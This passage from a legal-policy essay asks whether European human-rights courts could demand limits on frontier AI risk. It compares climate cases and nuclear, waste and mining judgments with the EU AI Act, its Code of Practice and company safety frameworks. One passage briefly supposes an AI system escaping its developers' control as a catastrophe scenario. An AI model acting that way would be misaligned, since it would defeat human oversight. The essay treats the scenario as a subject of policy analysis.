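| 2023 | Dubai stocktake | National targets "aligned with limiting global warming to 1.5°C" | Decision of the parties |

Small island states had pressed for a limit of 1.5°C because rising seas threaten their territory. At Cancún the parties agreed to consider strengthening the 2°C goal, possibly to 1.5°C, and five years later the Paris Agreement included both numbers.

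The IPCC published its special report on 1.5°C only in 2018, three years after the treaty. It concluded with high confidence that warming of 1.5°C "is not considered 'safe'" for most nations, communities, ecosystems and sectors. The report strengthened the case for 1.5°C over 2°C, because the risks are greater at 2°C. In Glasgow the parties recognised that the impacts would be much lower at 1.5°C and made that limit central to their commitment.

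### Why judges could use the figure

According to Knutti and colleagues, a climate target must use a quantity that relates clearly to the harm, that has accurate records, past and present, and that human activity changes in ways scientists understand. Global average temperature largely meets these conditions, and governments that disagree about climate policy can still look up the same number. Sea level and ocean heat do worse, because sea level would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures stopped rising, and records of ocean heat are too short. Temperature is imperfect too, since "pre-industrial" in IPCC usage referred to 1750, about a century before the instrumental record of global temperature begins.

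Warming also rises almost in a straight line with humanity's total carbon dioxide emissions, which states can limit. In Columbia Law School's *KlimaSeniorinnen and the Choice Between Imperfect Options*, the law professor Johannes Reich explains that each tonne has almost the same effect on global temperature, wherever and whenever someone emits it. This makes it possible to calculate a global carbon budget and divide it into national shares.

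The science came from the IPCC, a body that governments set up. The UN General Assembly endorsed its creation in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. Its experts review thousands of papers every five to seven years and attach a level of confidence to many of their findings. Government representatives then approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. A state that has done this can hardly argue in court that the findings are one faction's opinion. The states and organisations that appeared before the ICJ agreed that IPCC reports were the best available science.

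Governments had also formally accepted the goal. In *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe*, Eckes (2025) compared nineteen cases in which claimants asked courts to make states reduce their overall emissions. The governments did not deny having made climate commitments but argued that courts could not enforce them, a position that is harder to defend once those commitments are before the court.

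This acceptance has since weakened in the United States. Síofra O'Leary, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights, records in *Courts and climate change* (2026) that the country withdrew from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, from the IPCC a month later and from the 1992 convention in January 2026. The United States is not bound by the European Convention, so its departure does little to weaken the consensus among the 46 states that are.

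### A political choice about tolerable harm

Neither 1.5°C nor 2°C is a scientific finding. Knutti and colleagues, who are climate scientists, write that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target, although the Copenhagen Accord attributed the 2°C limit to "the scientific view". They call 2°C a political consensus on what policymakers thought achievable and tolerable. The IPCC could not have recommended a limit, because its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy.

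Nordhaus's later work shows how much the choice of a temperature limit depends on values. In 2008 he weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided and arrived at an optimal long-term warming of about 3.5°C. Someone who gives more weight to people in low-lying countries, or to the small chance of a collapse in ocean currents, would choose a much lower figure from similar evidence. Jaeger and Jaeger therefore defend 2°C as a focal point, a number that many parties can converge on because each expects the others to do so. In their view, the number has to be good enough to organise action around, but it need not be optimal.

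A government facing an AI complaint may argue that science has not established an acceptable level of risk. The climate history answers that argument well, because science never established one for climate change either, and governments chose the 1.5°C limit themselves. A stronger argument would be that governments have not chosen a level for AI.

### Urgenda, Neubauer and other benchmarks

In June 2015, six months before the Paris conference adopted the 1.5°C goal, a court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had brought the case. The 25% figure was the bottom of the range of 25–40% that the IPCC had set out in 2007 for limiting warming to 2°C. Switzerland's target fell short of the same range.

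The legal basis changed on appeal. The first court applied the duty of care in Dutch tort law and used the European Convention to interpret it. The appeal court in 2018 and the Supreme Court in 2019 relied directly on Articles 2 and 8 but kept the 25% target. Eckes explains that the Supreme Court drew on the precautionary principle in the 1992 climate convention and on the many decisions in which its parties had recognised the IPCC's findings. Although those decisions were not binding, the Supreme Court used them to determine what binding human rights required.

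Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a different benchmark in *Neubauer*, an order of 24 March 2021. Young people had argued that the national target, a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, was too weak. The German legislature had already put the Paris temperature goal into the Federal Climate Change Act, so the judges could rely on domestic law. They used a carbon budget that a national advisory council had calculated for 1.75°C, a figure that appears in no treaty. They let the 2030 target stand but held that the Act shifted too much of the burden onto the years after 2030 and that the legislature had to specify the later reductions. The judges were concerned about freedom, because if the present generation uses most of the budget, the next one will face drastic restrictions.

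Even when the temperature limit is agreed, a court must decide, among other things, how likely success has to be. In the *Klimaatzaak* case (2023), the Brussels Court of Appeal accepted a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, while the Dutch and German courts had assumed about 67%. The Brussels court then took the lowest emissions reduction in the range before it, 55% by 2030 instead of 65%. It defended the 50% scenario as not unreasonable according to the best available science. Eckes objects that scientists can estimate the odds but cannot determine which odds the law requires. She is right, and her objection applies with more force to AI, where the law would have to limit the probability of catastrophe itself.

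In *Friends of the Irish Environment* (2020), Ireland's Supreme Court struck down the government's climate plan because the plan was not specific enough to satisfy an Irish statute. O'Leary notes that the ruling did not refer to the IPCC. The High Court of England and Wales refused to let the charity Plan B Earth challenge British climate policy because the court thought it risked exceeding its competence. O'Leary observes that many of the more cautious courts gave little prominence to the science and treated the climate treaties as relevant background rather than binding law.

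### The International Court of Justice on 1.5°C and due diligence

The Paris Agreement names two temperatures and describes the lower one, 1.5°C, as an additional effort. The ICJ held that the decisions at Glasgow and Dubai expressed the parties' agreement on how to interpret the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, courts take such agreements into account when they interpret a text. The ICJ therefore considered 1.5°C to be "the parties' agreed primary temperature goal", even though the treaty had not been amended.

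It reached this conclusion when states already seemed likely to miss the goal, so a legal goal can evidently remain valid even when it probably won't be met. O'Leary cites a 2025 World Meteorological Organization estimate of a 70% chance that average warming for 2025–2029 would exceed 1.5°C.

The ICJ held that each national climate pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and that all the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It rejected some governments' argument that the content of their pledges was a matter for their own discretion. This weakens Judge Eicke's objection that the Paris Agreement left every state to decide what it owed. It also partly answers Reich's argument that Strasbourg had turned duties to make an effort into duties to achieve a result, though the ICJ did treat the duty to carry out a pledge as one of effort, requiring measures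 reasonably capable of achieving it.

The ICJ's scheme only partly matches the Strasbourg distinction between goals and means. States have limited discretion over how ambitious their pledges are, and they may choose their own domestic measures. But the ICJ called the standard of due diligence "stringent" for both pledges and measures, and it did not use the Strasbourg idea of a margin of appreciation. It also described the temperature goal as a means of achieving the 1992 convention's objective. Whether a target counts as a goal therefore depends on which measures or objectives it is compared with, and lawyers arguing about an AI capability threshold would face the same difficulty.

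Much of what the ICJ said about due diligence comes from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The duty to prevent significant environmental harm depends on the combined probability and severity of the harm, so a less likely harm can matter if it would be severe enough. States must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk, and they must not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the science is uncertain. The standards relevant to due diligence can include non-binding ones.

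Like the assessment duty in the Norwegian case, these duties do not depend on an agreed number, so an applicant in an AI case could rely on them. However, they concern environmental harm, and a pandemic started with a model's help may not qualify. The ICJ traced the duty partly to its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, under which a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. That principle is wider, but extending the detailed climate duties to AI would be a new step. The opinion also does not bind governments, although Carbon Brief's *ICJ* expects it to have significant influence in court.

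### The Inter-American Court: 1.5°C as a minimum

On 3 July 2025, three weeks before the ICJ gave its opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued an advisory opinion requested by Chile and Colombia. The Inter-American opinion went further than Strasbourg had. According to Verfassungsblog's *A Blueprint for Rights-Based Climate Action* (2025), it recognised a right to a healthy climate and required every member of the Organization of American States to set a binding emissions target with deadlines. States must make the target as ambitious as possible and strengthen it over time. They must also regulate companies, with heavier duties for the largest emitters.

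The Inter-American Court called 1.5°C a "minimum starting point" because people in the region would remain at risk even if the world met it. This is consistent with the IPCC's 2018 finding, and it shows that a human rights court need not treat the limit governments negotiated as the one rights require. Judges would find it harder to set a stricter limit without a political agreement to build on, because they would also have to choose the starting point.

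Strasbourg does not have to follow the Inter-American Court. It may cite the opinion as evidence of where international law is heading.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

Frontier AI has no equivalent of global temperature. Developers and government institutes can measure capabilities, such as whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory protocol or breaks into a test network, but estimating the probability of mass death from those measurements requires judgment.

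AI also lacks a known relation between activity and harm. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, but nobody can say how many expected deaths a given amount of it adds, and a well-guarded model may be less dangerous than a weaker one that thieves can copy. This gap may matter less for AI because courts needed such a relation in climate cases mainly to divide a worldwide total among nearly 200 states. Frontier developers are in a few countries, and a single model could cause the harm alone, so the state that hosts its developer would not have to work out its share of a global budget before acting.

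A scientific body for AI exists in an early form. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. About thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated experts to advise the writers, but the writers decide its content. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel must report every year without prescribing policy or covering military uses.

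Like the IPCC, both summarise research without recommending a limit, and their yearly reports suit a fast-moving technology better than a cycle of five to seven years. The important difference is that governments do not approve either body's findings line by line. This has advantages, since Eckes notes that unanimous approval leads the IPCC to leave out controversial points and settle on what everyone can accept. But a government in court could say that the AI reports give the views of respected experts and that it never adopted them. Judges could still rely on the reports as evidence, but the reports would be weaker proof that the government had accepted the facts.

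States have formally agreed about as much on AI risk as they had on climate in 1992, when the UN climate convention set the goal of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate system but gave no numerical limit. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also contains no limit, and its legal footing is weaker because it is not a treaty. Red lines and numerical ceilings for AI remain proposals.

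A court would not need all four features for every kind of order. The Irish case suggests that a national statute can be enough if the government has failed to comply with it, and *Neubauer* suggests that a legislature can supply the accepted goal by itself. A duty to investigate needs only plausible evidence of danger, which the existing AI reports could help to provide. But in these climate cases, every court that required a particular level of protection had something to measure, a scientific basis for the figure, and a commitment by the state, even if only a political one.

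Acceptance is the easier of the missing features to supply. Governments wrote 1.5°C into a treaty before the IPCC had reported on it, and they could agree just as quickly on a maximum yearly probability of an AI catastrophe. But no regulator could reliably tell whether a developer exceeded that maximum.

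## Nuclear plants, mines and waste sites: dangerous activities without an agreed limit

People living near nuclear reactors, mines and rubbish tips were complaining to the European Court of Human Rights long before the climate cases. The Court decided their cases without an international figure comparable to the 1.5°C warming limit. Some countries set numerical limits on the risk of nuclear accidents, but the Court did not rely on one in either of the Swiss nuclear cases. Switzerland won both, while Turkey, Romania and Italy lost cases about waste and mining. The contrast suggests what a court could demand of a state on AI before governments agree on how much risk is acceptable.

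### Two Swiss nuclear plants

In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg nuclear power station asked the Swiss government to extend its licence indefinitely and let it raise production by 10%. The authorities received more than 28,000 objections, most of them from Germany and Austria. Ten people living four to five kilometres from the plant argued that it had serious, irreparable construction defects and asked the government to close it. The government extended the licence to the end of 2002, and Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court.

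The residents complained that they could not appeal against the licensing decision. Article 6 of the Convention entitles people to have a court decide genuine disputes over their civil rights under national law. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the Grand Chamber accepted that Swiss law protected the residents' physical integrity and that the dispute was genuine. But the licensing decision also had to be "directly decisive" for that right, and the judges found by twelve votes to eight that the connection was too remote. The residents had not shown that each of them personally faced a danger that was not only serious but also specific and, "above all, imminent".

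Neighbours of a second plant, Beznau II, brought more evidence in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). They relied on a report in which a German research institute concluded that Switzerland was accepting risks other countries would no longer tolerate. The Court gave more weight to the Swiss nuclear inspectorate and safety commission, whose conclusions later international inspections tended to confirm. The Court again found Article 6 inapplicable, this time by twelve votes to five. It thought the applicants were partly objecting to nuclear energy as such, and held that how best to regulate it was "a policy decision for each Contracting State to take according to its democratic processes".

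A government defending its record on AI would quote that sentence. It could add that people who fear an AI catastrophe are in no more specific or imminent danger than people living next to a reactor.

### Limits of the nuclear rulings

Both cases were about access to a court. The sentence on policy comes from the Court's explanation that Article 6 does not require any particular scheme for regulating nuclear power. The Court did not decide whether Swiss regulation protected life well enough to satisfy Article 2, and it did not apply a margin of appreciation to the level of risk. *Athanassoglou* therefore does not establish that a state may choose any level of danger it likes.

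One part of the judgment is more helpful to governments. The applicants also relied on Article 13, which guarantees a remedy to anyone with an arguable complaint under another article of the Convention. The European Court of Human Rights held that they had no arguable claim under Article 2 or Article 8 because the link between the licensing decision and their rights was too remote. It took this reasoning from its analysis of Article 6 and did not examine what the duty to protect life requires of a nuclear regulator. Even so, the Grand Chamber found that a small chance of a catastrophe at a closely supervised plant did not give its neighbours an arguable complaint.

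The dissenting judges thought the test was too strict. The five dissenters in *Athanassoglou* wrote that it is "virtually impossible" to prove an imminent danger from an inherently dangerous installation, since past catastrophes had been unforeseen. In *Balmer-Schafroth*, Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, asked whether people "first have to be irradiated" before they can go to court. This objection is at least as strong for AI, because an accident might be the first clear evidence that the danger was imminent.

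Pettiti also distinguished the political decision to use nuclear energy, which he would have left to the government, from decisions about whether a particular plant meets its safety conditions, which he thought courts must be able to review. This almost reverses the split in *KlimaSeniorinnen* by leaving the goal to the government and putting the measures under review. But Pettiti was asking whether a government had followed its own safety law, and a state's wide discretion to choose measures has never allowed it to ignore those it has already enacted.

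The facts also favoured Switzerland. The Beznau licence was limited in time and came with technical conditions. An inspectorate supervised the plant and assessed its safety on technical grounds alone, with a full review about every ten years. A state without any licensing or inspection of frontier AI could quote *Athanassoglou*, but its evidence would be much weaker.

### The Ümraniye rubbish tip

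*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul that had operated since the early 1970s beside a slum built without permission. In May 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane from the decomposing waste could explode. It exploded in April 1993, killing thirty-nine people, including nine close relatives of the applicant.

The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 2. According to a summary of the judgment by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the duty to protect life applies with particular force to inherently dangerous industrial activities. The state's primary duty is to have laws and institutions that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, this includes rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision, which the Court later carried over into climate law in paragraph 538 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*. These rules must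 suit the level of potential risk and require the people responsible to take practical precautions.

Turkey had a margin of appreciation in choosing its precautions. But the authorities knew that people might die, and they had not installed a system to extract the gas, although they could have done so without diverting excessive resources. The judges therefore did not have to decide what yearly probability of an explosion would have been tolerable.

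### Cyanide in Baia Mare

In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived 100 metres from a plant in the Romanian city of Baia Mare that used sodium cyanide to extract gold from mining waste. The authorities knew about the plant's risks before they licensed it. In 1993 the environment ministry's research institute warned that a leak or a collapsing dyke could contaminate rivers and groundwater, and the wind could carry droplets containing cyanide towards people's homes. It saw no risk of poisoning as long as the operator followed the rules and had no accident, but it could not estimate how much dust and cyanide aerosol the plant would release. The institute still supported the project. It expected the state to make a profit of $8.8 million and thought the plant would not significantly change a region that was already industrial.

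At public meetings in November and December 1999, residents asked how the plant would affect their health and water. The record of the first meeting contains no answers, and officials presented no impact study at the second. The plant received its environmental permit on 21 December, although a later expert report suggested that it had been running since June.

On 30 January 2000 about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water escaped into nearby rivers. It travelled 800 kilometres in two weeks, through Hungary and Serbia, and reached the Black Sea. A task force requested by the European Union's environment commissioner blamed badly designed ponds with no emergency overflow, permits for plans that did not suit the local climate, and poor monitoring. Employees had checked the water level only by eye. The task force found no direct evidence of harm to human health. According to the Council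 of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania*, the government then issued new permits that let the company keep storing chemicals in the reservoir where the dam had broken.

The Tătars had relied on the right to life, but the Court dealt with the case under Article 8. The Tătars could not prove that cyanide had worsened Paul's asthma, but the Court found a serious risk to their health and well-being. It held that Romania had to assess that risk both when it licensed the plant and after the accident, as InforMEA explains. Romania had not done this adequately at either stage. According to ECHR Blog's *Environmental Pollution Judgment* (2009), Romania had also failed to give the public access to the scientific studies, and the Court referred twice to the precautionary principle.

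The applicants accepted that Romania had a certain margin of appreciation, but the government still lost because its main failures came before and after the decision it was entitled to make. The Court could condemn the poor assessment without ruling that a state may never allow cyanide to be used so close to homes.

An applicant in an AI case could use *Tătar* to argue that a government must not wait for proof of injury before acting. The case is less helpful when the existence of the danger is disputed, because everyone in *Tătar* knew cyanide was poisonous and the uncertainty was about how much would reach people and what it would do to them.

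### Toxic waste in Campania

*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is by far the largest of these cases. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste, some of it hazardous, in the part of Campania known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires". The affected area covers ninety municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants.

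A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988 and that cancer rates were rising. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups told Parliament that gangs were systematically burying hazardous waste, but the state kept his statements secret until 2013. A second commission called in 1998 for research into a possible link between the dumping and cancer. By 2002 the regional environment agency had found about 980 illegal tips. Italy did not adopt a general measure to establish the extent of the pollution until December 2013.

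Italy argued that no one had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. The Court did not require such proof and asked instead whether there was a "real and imminent" risk to life, a test it said could not be reduced to a general rule. The risk was real because the activities were inherently dangerous and early studies had raised credible concerns about deadly effects. It was imminent because the applicants had lived for a long time in municipalities that the state had listed as affected, amid pollution that had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades". On this reading, continuing exposure made the risk imminent, and applicants did not have to show that a death was close.

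The Court also took a precautionary approach to the remaining uncertainty. The general risk had long been known, so a lack of scientific certainty about its effect on one applicant could not remove the state's duty to protect. An important part of that duty is to investigate, and otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could use its own failure to investigate as proof that it had no duty. This is probably the most useful passage in the case law for a complaint about a risk that a government has never properly studied.

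On the choice of practical measures, the judges gave Italy "wide latitude", and all the more because the problem was exceptionally complex. They then examined what it had done in great detail:

- The 2013 measure covered only agricultural land and the water used to irrigate it. By 2021 the authorities had not begun to test some of the plots identified as risky.
- A 2014 law required a regulation on assessing contaminated farmland within ninety days, but the government took until 2019 to adopt it.
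- Only seven municipalities were reported to have set up the registers of polluted sites that a regional law required.
- Until 2015 the criminal law on environmental offences was slow to develop and of doubtful effect.
- The authorities published individual studies but had no comprehensive strategy for telling residents about the risks.

The Court called the delay before 2013 unacceptable and found that Italy had not shown the diligence that the danger required. According to FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), this was the first violation of Article 2 in a case about environmental pollution. The finding was unanimous (Verfassungsblog, *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life*, 2025). The seven judges included Tim Eicke, who had dissented in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. He could thus accept a demanding review of whether a state had dealt with a known danger, even though he had rejected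 a reduced margin for climate goals.

In an unusually specific remedy, the Court gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy, create an independent monitoring mechanism and set up a public information platform. It had given Switzerland no such instructions in the climate case. *Cannavacciuolo* suggests that a state can lose some of its freedom to choose its means after decades of failure, although the Court still left the content of the strategy to Italy.

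In the same judgment, however, the Court held that the *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule allowing an association to act for its members applied only to climate change, and it rejected the complaints of the associations that had joined the case. An organisation worried about AI would face the same obstacle unless the Court made another exception.

### How the Court judges a framework without setting a limit

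The judgments against Turkey, Romania and Italy don't specify how much danger a state may accept. The Court could avoid the question because it had other standards to apply, most of which came from the states themselves. Turkey had its experts' warning, and Romania had an impact study listing the ways cyanide could escape. Italy's parliamentary commissions had described the problems for two decades, and its government had missed deadlines set by Italian law. A court doesn't need expertise in toxicology to compare such documents with what the authorities did and see that they failed to act on them.

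Studies made in advance are particularly important to this method because they allow the authorities to design suitable rules and later allow judges to see what the authorities knew. A state that commissions no studies leaves less evidence that can be used against it, but after *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo* the failure to carry out an assessment can itself be a violation.

These cases leave the choice of means to the state but, unlike *KlimaSeniorinnen*, do not set a separate margin of appreciation for goals. The goal is to protect life, and the required level of protection is only implied by the requirement that rules suit the level of potential risk. Under this approach, a court could find against a state that had no rules for frontier AI developers, or that had rules and never enforced them. The court would not have to decide whether a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in a million is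 acceptable and one in a thousand is not.

The method becomes much weaker when a state has a working but lenient system. A government might license AI developers, inspect them and publish its assessments, but knowingly tolerate a level of risk that many experts consider reckless. Because the state has investigated and acted, the complaint would be about the level of risk itself. The Beznau applicants were in roughly this position. They argued that Swiss standards were lower than those of neighbouring countries, and the Court was unwilling to choose between the experts.

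A comparison with other industries might help an applicant. When the Swiss government licensed the Beznau nuclear plant, it reasoned that such a plant did not infringe the right to life if its safety procedures offered protection comparable to that of other generally accepted installations. The applicant could ask why a state that imposes strict safety conditions on reactors demands much less of a company whose product might kill as many people. No known Strasbourg judgment has used this comparison to set a minimum level of safety. The comparison would also require some estimate of the AI risk, and that estimate is missing.

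### How far frontier AI resembles these dangers

The waste and mining cases show what counts as a failure by the state. The analogy with AI is weakest at an earlier step, where an applicant must show that the danger is serious and close enough for the Convention to apply.

All three cases that states lost concerned dangers in identifiable places. *Cannavacciuolo* was somewhat less strict about location, because the Court accepted a danger with many sources spread over a large area. But the applicants still had to connect the danger to themselves by showing that they lived in one of the listed municipalities, and some complaints failed because the applicants could not do so. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model would threaten almost everyone, so an applicant's address would not connect the danger to them in particular. The Swiss government similarly refused to hear objectors from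 Austria when it considered the Beznau licence, because their risk was not significantly higher than that of the general population.

The three cases also reached Strasbourg after harm had occurred. People had died at Ümraniye, cyanide had poisoned several rivers, and cancer rates had risen in Campania. But Article 8 can apply before harm occurs. In *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the Court applied it to a gold mine because people risked being exposed to dangerous effects, and found a violation. An environmental impact assessment had identified the dangers, and this linked the mine to the applicants' private lives. An official assessment of a frontier model might establish a similar link if it described how the model could contribute to mass death, although it would still not distinguish one applicant from anyone else.

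Another difference is that scientists already understood how methane, cyanide and dioxins harm people, whereas experts disagree about whether some AI catastrophes are possible at all. Misuse is closer to the existing cases than loss of human control, because a pathogen's lethality is well established and the uncertainty is about how much a model helps someone make one. If the Court ever extended this case law to AI, it would probably do so more readily for a complaint about biological weapons than for one about an AI system escaping its developers' control.

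In *Öneryıldız* the Court observed that public authorities are often the only bodies with enough knowledge to explain a disaster caused by a dangerous activity under their responsibility. With frontier AI, however, the developer usually knows more than the government. The state's duty still covers dangers it ought to have known about, as well as those it knew about. Once there are credible warnings, a government that has never required developers to report their test results would therefore have difficulty arguing that it did not know about a dangerous capability.

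Frontier AI therefore resembles a nuclear plant more than a polluted region when a court asks whether the danger is close enough, because the feared catastrophe has not happened. A state that leaves developers unsupervised looks more like Turkey, Romania or Italy when the court asks whether the authorities did their job. The applicant would have to succeed on both questions, and the Strasbourg cases help much more with the second.

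## The EU Code of Practice and company safety frameworks: who sets acceptable AI risk now

Under the waste and mining cases, a state with no rules for a dangerous industry is easy to fault. Most European states now have rules for frontier AI. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and many developers have also promised to keep risk below some limit. But neither the law nor the promises give a figure for that limit, and in practice each company mostly sets its own.

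Four instruments matter here:

| Instrument | Operative words | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Companies proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" | A voluntary way of complying with the Act |
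| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 16 | States adopt measures for the "identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation of risks" | Apparently not yet in force |

The Act and the convention both largely exclude national security.

### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how it had chosen them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies agreed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".

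Each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. The threshold resembles a protective goal, and the promise to stop gives it some force, but two signatories can keep that promise while accepting very different levels of danger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one but not published it.

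An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights could cite the companies' commitments to show that the industry itself regards some risks as intolerable. The commitments are weaker evidence of agreement among states, which the Court relied on in the climate case, because companies made them.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread widely. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks. Developers must test these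 models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Article 55 sets no maximum for either.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market from that date (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, gained the power to enforce the duties a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed other parts of the Act but not the systemic-risk duties (The National Law Review). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

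The Commission has begun to use these powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A government defending its record could therefore point to an active regulator, although requests for information do not settle how much risk is acceptable.

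The word "acceptable" comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, a company that has signed must go through these steps before it puts a model on the market:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks and develops scenarios for each.
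2. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be numerical, but a word such as "moderate" or "critical" is also allowed.
3. It compares the model with measurable risk tiers, which the company has defined mainly by capability. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached.
4. It applies a safety margin for uncertainty, for example because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do.
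5. It goes ahead only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again.

The company has to justify its criteria in writing and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, it must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, so they cannot freely adjust it when they want to release a model. This restriction is fairly loose, though, because a company may update its framework if it records what changed and why.

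The Code sets no standard of its own for judging whether a company's tiers are acceptable. A developer that tolerates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that its model contributes to a pandemic could complete all five steps, and so could one that tolerates only a one-in-a-million chance. The recitals endorse the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess, but they do not specify how much precaution is enough.

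The AI Office may also struggle to compare companies' answers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, and finds that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring any particular one. The taxonomy would help the regulator, but each company would still set its own level of acceptable risk.

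The Commission could impose a limit indirectly. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To do so, it would need its own view of how much risk is too much, and it is not known to have published one.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds states and affects companies only through them. Under Article 16, a state must have measures to manage AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take due account of the severity and probability of potential impacts and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. The state must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

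The convention's first published drafts distinguished "significant" from "unacceptable" risk, and the latter could lead to a full or partial ban. The negotiators removed these levels early on, and the final text contains no risk categories. The reasons are unknown because the talks were confidential. A state need only "address" the risks that most private companies create, and according to the convention's explanatory report, it may do so partly through voluntary measures.

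An applicant can use the convention to support a duty to have some system for managing risk, but it is of little help in showing how much protection that system must achieve. A government could even cite the deleted levels as a sign that states considered a common classification and decided against it. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it does not appear to have reached that number by early December 2026.

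### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Most companies express their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. For example, one threshold in the OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed is met if a model speeds up AI research so much that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months. Thresholds like this are useful because testers can look for the ability before release and the company can prepare safeguards for it.

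But a capability is only a proxy for risk, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Safety engineers normally measure risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. If a model can help make a pathogen, whether deaths result also depends on how many people want to make one, what materials they can obtain and how well the safeguards work. A capability threshold determines when the company must act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

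Other industries have figures for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. If the instructions for making a poison are already in a library, a model that repeats them may add very little. Choosing the baseline is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model were 10% riskier than the one before, every release would seem to add little risk, but after eight releases the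 risk would have more than doubled.

Some company policies allow for comparisons with competitors. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer built equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The Code of Practice contains a similar comparison in its rules on model theft, which exempt any model less capable than one the public can already download.

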